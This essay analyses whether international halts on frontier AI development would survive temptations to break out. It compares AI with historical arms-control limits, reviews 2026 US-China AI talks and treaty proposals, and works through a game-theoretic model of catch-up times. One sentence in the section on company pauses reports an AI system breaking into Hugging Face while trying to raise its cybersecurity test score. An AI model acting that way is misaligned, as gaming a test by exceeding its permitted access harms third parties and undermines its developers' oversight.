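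Notice periods should matter most when a state sees a temporary strategic opportunity. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarizes the theory that a withdrawal clause works as insurance. States join more readily if they know they can leave when others do or when circumstances change. A long notice period also protects them against opportunism, since a partner cannot leave the moment it sees an advantage. A source for both ideas is Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), which compared the notice periods of 86 international agreements. Finke reports that four months would fall at the 28th percentile, so roughly 60 of the agreements had longer notice periods.

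Against that background, some of the most important arms limits have been quick to leave:

| Limit | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | Japan gave two years and two days |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months | The United States gave six months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | North Korea gave one day, and counted the rest from 1993 |
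| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | The Soviet Union gave none and cheated |
| Test moratorium of 1958 | None | The Soviet Union gave two days |

Five cases cannot prove anything about notice periods in general, and the North Korean case shows that a state can ignore the rule if it is willing to have its exit disputed. A notice period can also only prevent a state from exploiting an opportunity that ends before the notice does. The two-year rule did not deter Japan, whose naval planners hoped for an advantage that would last longer than that.

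Comparing exit rates under long and short notice periods would not settle the matter either, because states choose the notice periods. Timothy Meyer's *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* analyses how negotiators make an agreement easier or harder to leave when one party is gaining power. A government that expects to want to leave will ask for easy exit terms. If treaties with short notice periods lose more members, the reason may be that the states that insisted on short notice were already more likely to leave.

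Averell Schmidt used data on all the treaties registered with the United Nations to study the effects of withdrawal. He finds that it damages relations with the treaty's other members, who later ratify fewer agreements with the departing state. He also examines France's withdrawal in the 1960s from the agreement governing NATO forces on its soil, which angered its allies even though they had expected it. A government tempted to abandon a limit at a strategic opportunity would have to weigh such damage against its gains. But the damage does not always prevent new agreements. The United States and Britain signed a test ban treaty with the Soviet Union less than two years after it broke the moratorium.

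Schmidt's data could not include the breakouts of 1934 and 1961, because the United Nations did not exist when Japan gave notice and the test moratorium was never a treaty. The data also omit secret cheating, which leaves no notice to count. The US State Department reports every year on whether other countries are complying with arms control agreements, but it is judging US rivals, and the disputes over Lop Nur and the Russian experiments show that its findings can fall well short of general acceptance.

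The larger gap is in the evidence of what leaders believed. Records of exits include the date, the treaty and sometimes an official reason, which is enough to calculate how often states leave. To learn how often a window of opportunity makes them leave, a researcher would have to estimate, for each year a limit was in force, what every government thought it could gain by breaking out and how long it expected the chance to last. For the Soviet Union in 1961, the best evidence on those points is the notes of a few private conversations that stayed secret for decades.

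## What is known so far about AI halts

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have joined an AI halt. Any effective halt would have to include the United States and China, which have agreed only to keep talking and to keep humans involved in military decisions.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on 25 September 2026. Afterwards their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Neither statement limits what anyone may build. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump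 intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Xi wanted, in vague terms, for AI to stay "under human control".

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

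Even a precise version of this rule would cover only the use of AI, so a state could obey it while developing more capable systems as fast as it liked. Bessent said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December.

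### Three proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for a halt, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American organization wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before it is safe. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Finke assumes a similar limit. A third proposal, which appeared online shortly before the September summit, would set the limit by how long a defector would need to reach dangerous capability.

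| Proposal | Halt trigger | Exit terms | Expected response to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The agreement's entry into force, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations | No end date; 12 months' notice, and the departing state gives up its AI chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
| Finke | A cap on computing power, at a level left open | Ends after five years, with a possible two-year extension; four months' notice | Mainly damage to reputation |
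| Limit based on time to danger | Any capability from which a defector could reach dangerous AI in less than two to three years | Not specified | Possible force against the most harmful defectors, with no details |

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a low cap. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the cap would allow. The halt would therefore begin as soon as the agreement took effect, without anyone first having to measure a dangerous capability. People could keep using existing systems. Smaller training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, would need approval and monitoring.

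Scher and colleagues give two reasons for stopping so early. Nobody can reliably predict what size of training run would produce a dangerous system. And once such a system exists, inspectors would have to check what people use it for, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

A cap on computing power would not stop AI progress by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued for the five years of Finke's agreement, a training run at the cap would be as effective at the end as a run 243 times as large would have been at the start. A cap would probably slow improvements in algorithms, since researchers use the same chips for their experiments, but Finke accepts that development would continue. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose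 AI more capable or much cheaper to train.

Their exit terms are unusually harsh. A state could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. It would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment under supervision. Other states could still use force against it later if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would deter a state that had merely lost interest in the agreement, but a state that wanted to leave in order to build advanced AI would have a strong reason to skip the notice and keep its chips.

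A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The governing council could then call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to the seizure or bombing of data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate against such an attack. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

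Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer those strikes with, but the United States and China both have them, so each would take a grave risk by bombing the other's data centres. They would also be the council's first members. The council could approve a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites, much as Soviet negotiators had at first wanted to do at Geneva. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead uses majority votes in a council of 15. Scher and colleagues rely more on American and Chinese intelligence agencies, which would receive all the inspection data and judge compliance for themselves.

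Scher and colleagues also describe what they call a hypothetical path to their agreement, starting with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and then secure channels between officials. What Trump and Xi agreed to in the autumn of 2026 looks a little like those early steps, but governments can take them without intending to go further.

Finke's agreement would be much easier to leave. During its five years, a new organization would propose conditions for loosening the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on these conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke points out that, with a fixed end date, developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to speed up.

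A member could also withdraw early, again by citing extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a state outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to train a system at the cap. Members would need to be free of the limit before that state finished its data centre, so Finke bases the four months' notice on the fastest construction time so far. But a member that left for a less defensive reason would be free just as soon, and would still have all its chips. Its rivals would have to give notice on the same day to be free at the same time.

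Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is an odd precedent, since it had a withdrawal clause and Japan used it.

The third proposal is the only one built around the time a defector would need. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Under the proposal, a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best permitted AI should need at least two to three years to build a dangerous one, defined as AI that can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack. The margin is longer than Iran's because AI helps build its own successors, which makes progress so hard to forecast that a margin experts put at three years might turn out to be one.

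The limit could also move down. If someone published a better training method, regulators might order companies to destroy their most capable models or give up some of their chips. Regulators could also allow a stronger model if companies held fewer chips.

On the proposal's own assumptions, however, AI has already passed the limit. At current rates, fully self-improving AI would be only one or two years away, which is less than the proposed margin. The proposal therefore suggests destroying some existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-6. Governments would have to give up systems that people already use and value, which is probably harder than not building new ones.

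A halt could also be triggered when AI reaches a measured capability. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses this idea. It defines "pacing" as controlling when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a specified capability. In the group's longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, countries coordinate before they regulate seriously at home, but the group now says that starting with domestic rules may be better.

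### How quickly a rival could respond

Finke cites an estimate that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

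These figures are for an open race, and a halt would change them. The gap might shrink during a halt, because Chinese developers could work up to the cap while American ones stood still. After a breakout, the number of chips on each side would matter more. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, though he was defending export restrictions at the time and had reason to stress how well they worked. If he is right, China might need much longer than seven months to match an American breakout.

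Construction times also give a rough idea of the response lag. According to figures Finke uses from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt centre, which would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, would take 12 months. A state that had to build a data centre before it could respond would lag by at least that long.

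A state that already had enough chips could move much faster. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second. If chips run at half that speed on average, a training run would take roughly this long:

| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years |
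| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, no one could keep more than 16 chips together outside a monitored site, so a small hidden group of chips would be of little use to a cheat. But a state with 100,000 chips in monitored data centres could expel the inspectors and exceed the cap on training the same day. In just over three weeks, it could finish a training run 100 times as large as the cap.

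A real project would take longer, since engineers would have to prepare data, fix failures and test the results. But a rival with as many chips could work at the same speed. The response lag might then depend mostly on how soon the rival's leaders noticed the breakout and decided to respond. Matching a defector quickly also does more to keep an agreement stable in this situation than in any other.

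Scher and colleagues considered having states dismantle their chips and chip factories. A defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to stop it. They chose to let states keep the chips because people benefit from the AI systems that run on them. But their draft allows the council to limit chip production, so that no state can build up a stockpile before leaving.

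### Evidence on what governments would choose

Surveys give only indirect evidence about whether a government would stay in a halt. Finke judges that public support for limiting AI development is plausible in the United States and Britain, but finds little data from most other countries. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

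People who hold such views might well support a halt. But a leader deciding whether to leave one would have different information, perhaps including a secret report that the country or its rival was close to a decisive lead.

A tabletop exercise, in which people play governments in an invented crisis, could come closer to that decision. Players would need private and sometimes misleading information about their rival's progress, and several chances to leave the halt. Organizers would have to run many games, varying the value of a lead and how long it would last, to learn whether either affected the players' choices. Even then, players might take more risks than real leaders, who would have to face the consequences.

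### What companies have done

AI companies have already had to choose between slowing down and staying ahead. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of seeking regulation that would protect their own companies. Critics also asked why an industry that could stop its own work wanted Washington to do it.

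One argument is that a company that stops alone falls behind and changes little. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Fudan University summarizes a report that makes the same argument, and concludes that a pause should cover leading laboratories in several countries, with checks that they have stopped.

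Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this argument. In February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company later suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range missiles. The leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told the magazine that he did not think the proposal was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

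In November Anthropic briefly slowed down on its own. Amodei announced on the 30th that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and its security against theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

OpenAI paused its own training earlier in the year after an AI system trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the pause.

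Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay might make Anthropic lose its lead without much changing when dangerous AI arrives, since its competitors can keep working.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all leading companies, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. In Anthropic's defence, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

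This is weak evidence about how states would behave. A company's policy is a promise to itself and the public, and the company can change it without notice. Its competitors have promised nothing in return and have no right to inspect its data centres. A government that joined a treaty would have to restrain all its companies at once, so none of them would lose business to a domestic competitor by complying.

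States also have more at stake than companies, and more ways to respond. A company that falls behind may lose customers and investors, while a government may fear losing a war. A government can answer a breakout with sanctions, export controls or force, and it can start a large programme of its own. If a competitor kept training, Anthropic could do little except resume training itself.

The February decision shows how fragile a promise to stop can be when nobody else has made one. The unilateral Soviet test halt of March 1958 had the same weakness. An AI halt would be mutual, and Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to keep a mutual promise.

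## What the cases predict for AI halts set at valuable thresholds

No government has yet had to keep a mutual promise about AI, so any forecast of how an AI halt would end has to borrow from other technologies. The worry about halts that begin at a valuable threshold fits into a short argument:

1. States leave limits when they see an advantage that will soon pass.
2. A halt triggered by a powerful AI capability begins when that advantage looks greatest.
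3. Such halts are therefore prone to breakout.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the record supports only a weaker version of each.

### Do states leave because an advantage is passing?

Neither main case is a clear example. Khrushchev wanted the tests mainly to put pressure on the West over Berlin. Japan's naval planners hoped for a lead lasting years, and the ministers probably agreed with them mainly out of fear. The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was not a response to a closing window either.

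The clearest closing window came in 1941, when Japan's navy expected the American fleet to pull far ahead within three years. That forecast contributed to the decision for war, but by then there were no naval limits left to break. Leaders who will start a war partly because of such a forecast might well leave a treaty because of one, so the premise could still hold in a future case.

The record better supports the broader claim that leaders abandon a limit when doing so serves a purpose they care about at the time, even if that purpose has little to do with the state of the technology. In one way this is worse for an AI halt, because political crises are common and hard to foresee. But it also weakens the link between breakout and the threshold, since a territorial dispute could also end a halt that began at a modest capability. A more valuable technology would still give leaders more to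 gain from resuming, or make resuming a more effective threat.

### Is the advantage greatest when the halt begins?

A government deciding whether to leave a halt has to compare the gain from resuming now with the gain from resuming later. A powerful capability could make both large. As in the worked example, a government has a reason to wait if the advantage is still growing, which may be the case with AI.

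*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and about half of the progress comes in the last three months, because better AI speeds up the research. A halt at the start of this period would come well before the rapid progress. Both states would also keep adding chips during the halt. On these assumptions, the halt would be safest at first, because a few months of renewed development would achieve more in the second year than in the first.

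Leaders might not see it that way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that governments could become extremely worried that a rival will use AI to gain a lasting ability to get its way in every field, even though nobody knows whether this is possible. This could be one of the imagined windows that Van Evera warned about. An online essay, *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, predicts that people will recognize only in hindsight the moment when AI becomes decisive. A government can't rush to exploit a moment it doesn't notice, but the essay concludes that the uncertainty will push rivals to act early.

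The premise also holds only if AI brings real military power, leaders fear losing the race more than losing control of AI, and negotiators have not set the trigger so low that nothing decisive can be reached quickly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) debates the first of these conditions.

Calling a halt "prone to breakout" also means little without a time limit. An online post, *A short summary of AI 2040*, predicts that a complete and permanent pause "will almost certainly fall apart within a few years (or decades)". Most agreements in history would fit that forecast, including the test moratorium and the Washington treaty.

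### Neither limit began at a peak

These cases are hard to apply mainly because neither limit began when the weapon was most valuable. The moratorium began just after large test series, so the Soviet Union gave up very little in the first year. The Washington treaty followed an exhausting war. Its signatories made a real sacrifice by scrapping ships they had already begun, but finishing them would have cost money that governments wanted to save.

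The temptation to leave grew after the limits took effect, as untested warheads accumulated and admirals planned bigger ships. The cases can therefore help predict whether a halt will last as the stakes rise, but not whether states would enter one when the stakes are already high. The 1963 treaty does not help answer the second question, because Khrushchev accepted it after the two largest years of Soviet testing. If this pattern holds for AI, states will rush to train their best systems just before a halt begins, as the nuclear powers rushed to test in September and October 1958.

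The main powers have shown little sign so far of wanting to stop at a valuable threshold. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that the United States and China were still racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks. If they did stop at such a threshold, they would have resisted a stronger temptation than governments faced when they accepted limits in 1922 or 1958, so their halt might be more durable than the historical cases suggest.

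This reassurance would not apply if governments signed early and the halt took effect years later. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a forecast, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 but make the main sacrifice, pausing frontier development, only in 2035. As the trigger approached, either government could give notice of withdrawal or deny that its AI had reached the trigger. Engineers in the leading state would probably be the first to know whether it had, so the government with the most to give up would also have the best evidence of whether the halt was due.

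### Five predictions

The cases support five predictions about a halt that states have already joined. All of them have counterexamples.

States will keep preparing during the halt, as Soviet crews and American laboratories did during the moratorium and Japanese gun designers did under the naval treaties. Preparation for an AI breakout might need no special order, because companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers. But states can also neglect their ability to resume. In September 1961 the United States lacked even a suitable site for atmospheric tests, and a state that complied with an AI halt might be just as unprepared.

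The side able to resume faster will be more tempted to leave. The Soviet Union began a full series of atmospheric tests within two months of deciding to, which the United States could not have done. This fits the worked example, in which breakout is more easily worthwhile when the rival is slower. Japan's exit fits too, even though the treaty restrained a country with far more shipyards. Its planners were betting that the Americans would be slow to copy one particular kind of ship, and that delay mattered more to them than the size of American industry.

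*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a better objection. It models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and varies the gap between them, the benefit of winning and the harm from losing control. Both states are most tempted to race when they are almost level. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the trailing state races for a small chance to overtake it, so the trailing state may be the more likely to leave a halt. The model treats the decision as a single choice, so it cannot show whether that state would leave in the first year of a halt or the fifth.

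Expected decline will tempt a state to abandon a halt more than present strength will. Japan's decision for war in 1941 supports this, as does Khrushchev's complaint that West Germany was growing more powerful every year. The exits from arms limits are weaker evidence. Leaving the naval treaties could not stop Japan's decline in tonnage, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty from a position of strength. Two presidents also refused to test during the moratorium, even though the Pentagon worried throughout it about losing its lead. This is the weakest of the five predictions, but it matters for AI because the leading state may be the one that expects to decline if its rival can keep working up to a common cap.

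A political crisis will set the date of the breakout, as the Berlin crisis did in 1961. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent example. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. But both countries said they would still keep to the caps, so the war ended the inspections without causing an open breakout. In Japan's case, a treaty deadline set the date instead of a crisis.

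A change of government can also end an agreement. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, under a president who had not signed it. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran kept complying at first and reduced its compliance only as American sanctions intensified. Scher and colleagues worry that if one state left an AI halt to race to superintelligence, others might follow. The Iranian case suggests there could be some time to prevent this, at least if the remaining state still hopes to save the agreement.

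A notice period will give warning but will not prevent exit. Japan and the United States both gave the notice their treaties required and then left. The United States was slow to respond to Japan. Congress did not vote to exceed the old treaty limits until May 1938. North Korea is a counterexample to both parts of the prediction. Its notice period in 1993 may have allowed time for a settlement that delayed its exit by ten years, and in 2003 the notice period gave almost no warning.

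Scher and colleagues propose that a state that gives notice of withdrawal must give up its chips before it leaves. They also suggest placing important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if their owner withdrew. This would make withdrawal much less attractive, but governments would have to keep their most valuable computers on another country's territory.

### How AI differs from warheads and battleships

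Five differences affect how well these predictions carry over:

| | Nuclear tests | Battleships | AI | Effect on risk of breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of preparation | Test sites visible, designs hidden | Hulls visible, gun calibre hidden | Data centres visible, research hidden | Lower for hardware, higher for research |
| Response lag | 14 days underground, 236 in the atmosphere | Several years | Days or weeks with spare chips, months without | Lower if both sides have chips |
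| Progress without a large facility | Design work, but proof needed an explosion | Design work only | Better training methods | Higher |
| Role of private firms | Small | Shipyards built to government orders | Firms own most leading models and chips | Probably higher |
| Whether a short lead can last | Partly, but it changed little | Yes, but it was of little use | Unknown | Much higher if leaders think it can |

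About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that states could declare to each other, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the *AI 2040* plan. That makes it difficult to build up chips in secret. It helps less in warning of an open breakout, because a data centre that is ready to train a forbidden system looks much like one that serves customers. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give either state a reason to stay in the halt as technology and relative power change. This is true, though a state that knows its rival is complying has one less reason to leave.

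AI compares most favorably with the older weapons in how quickly a rival could respond, provided the rival has enough chips. However, Kennedy's delay in resuming atmospheric tests was partly political. A government that had promised its public to stop building dangerous AI might also hesitate for months, even with enough chips.

Research that needs no large facility, however, can continue during a halt and make leaving it more valuable. A Soviet physicist could design a warhead during the moratorium but could not prove that it worked. AI researchers can test many new training methods on modest computers, and each improvement makes the first large training run after a state leaves the halt more powerful. Inspectors who count chips would miss most of this research, so each side would know less about what its rival could do after leaving.

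Eoin McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that governments control nuclear weapons, whereas private industry leads in AI. Companies would lose money during a halt and would lobby to end it. Finke expects them to work hard to meet whatever conditions would relax the limits, regardless of what the negotiators intended. This pressure makes an early lawful exit more likely. Their lead in AI may not make a surprise breakout easier, since a government would need the help of companies whose staff could object or talk to the press.

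The most important difference between these cases and AI could be whether a short lead can last. After 1961 neither superpower gained a lasting advantage large enough to change the other's policy. AI knowledge has so far spread quickly. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models anyone can download have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. But if AI took over AI research, a leader might pull away faster than its rival could copy it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that rivals are most likely to accept limited monitoring when neither can be sure that a temporary lead will become durable. A government that felt sure its lead would last would have a strong reason to leave a halt even if its rival could respond at once, because it would expect to win the race that followed.

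### A halt that begins when AI can do AI research

Suppose a halt takes effect when the leading state's AI can automate much of AI research and its rival is seven months behind. Seven months is a reasonable figure for the American lead over China. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from 4 to 14. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that tests AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a nine-month gap.

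Other measures make the two countries look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the gap between their best models at only 2.7 per cent. The gap also varies by skill. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and its British counterpart found that another Chinese model performed well below the newest leading models on cyber tasks. Two governments could easily disagree about who was ahead, and by how much, on the day the halt began.

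Gan's model starts from almost the same position, with AI that automates machine learning engineering and a follower six months behind. Computing power doubles every six months. The follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning at first accounts for about 81 per cent of its progress. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real countries.

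If we extend the model to a seven-month lead, the lead when the halt begins equals only about 7 per cent of the progress still needed to surpass human scientists in every field. If both states instead kept racing at full speed, seven months apart, the follower would have made only a quarter of that progress by the time the leader finished. The leader's generals would presumably know that a halt would keep their seven-month lead from becoming far more valuable.

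The danger then depends on what the halt freezes. If it stops everyone at the same capability, the follower can keep working and would draw level in about 12.6 months. The leader would see a closing window from the first day, and would be most tempted to leave while it still had a lead to extend. If the halt instead freezes each state where it stands, the lead remains seven months on paper. But chips keep accumulating, so a follower that resumed later would need less time to catch up with a leader that stayed put:

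| Months into the halt | Catch-up time with a six-month lead (Gan) | Catch-up time with a seven-month lead (same equations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 12.6 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 9.2 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 7.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.2 months |

A follower that openly broke out in the first year of a halt would gain little, because the leader would have many months to respond. Later, the follower's gain would depend on how quickly the leader decided what to do. Kennedy took almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests. A leader that took as long to restart would keep its lead if the follower broke out in the first year, but would lose it if the breakout came after a year and a half.

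Secret cheating would suit the follower better. Gan values mutual compliance at 2.5 for each state, a race at 1.0 and a secret advance that the rival fails to answer in time at 3.2. A cheat that the rival catches in time ends up in the race. If the chance of this is *p*, cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p*

This drops to 2.5, the value of complying, when *p* is about 32 per cent. Monitoring can therefore deter a state even if two attempts in three would succeed.

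As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. Once the follower needs less than about 6.9 months to catch up, effective monitoring costs each state more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. Monitoring reaches that point after 18.9 months if the lead is six months, and after about 21 if the lead is seven months and everything else is the same. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement with a six-month lead would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not work at all. These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, but the catch-up time would shrink under any values as long as the follower's computing power kept growing.

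A smaller gap in computing power would make the halt much more fragile. A follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, neither state would pay for that much.

The model also assumes that overtaking the leader is worth something in itself. In Gan's example, even if the follower secretly passes the leader during the halt, the leader still finishes first after it ends because the follower's own research is much slower. The follower would gain only if it could use its temporary lead immediately, perhaps for cyberattacks or to win concessions in a crisis.

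The leader would do best to break out openly, since it would be ahead from the first day. If the follower took four months to restart, a seven-month lead would grow to eleven. But under Finke's terms the leader would have to give four months' notice, and an alert follower could be ready to restart on the same day, leaving the leader with only its original seven months. The leader would leave lawfully only if it preferred an open race to the halt, and it would be tempted to skip the notice if it wanted a longer lead.

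If the Soviet case is a guide, either state would be most likely to leave a halt during a crisis over something like Taiwan. The parallel is imperfect, because Khrushchev could frighten people with a 50-megaton explosion and a training run has no comparable visible effect. A government that wanted to intimidate its rival would have to show what the new system could do, which would take at least as long as training it.

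Much of the growing danger in the second year comes from new chips. If the halt also froze the follower's computing power, its catch-up time would stay at about 16 months unless researchers found better training methods. But if both states had to stop adding chips, companies would find it harder to expand the AI services people already use, and both governments would face more pressure to end the halt.
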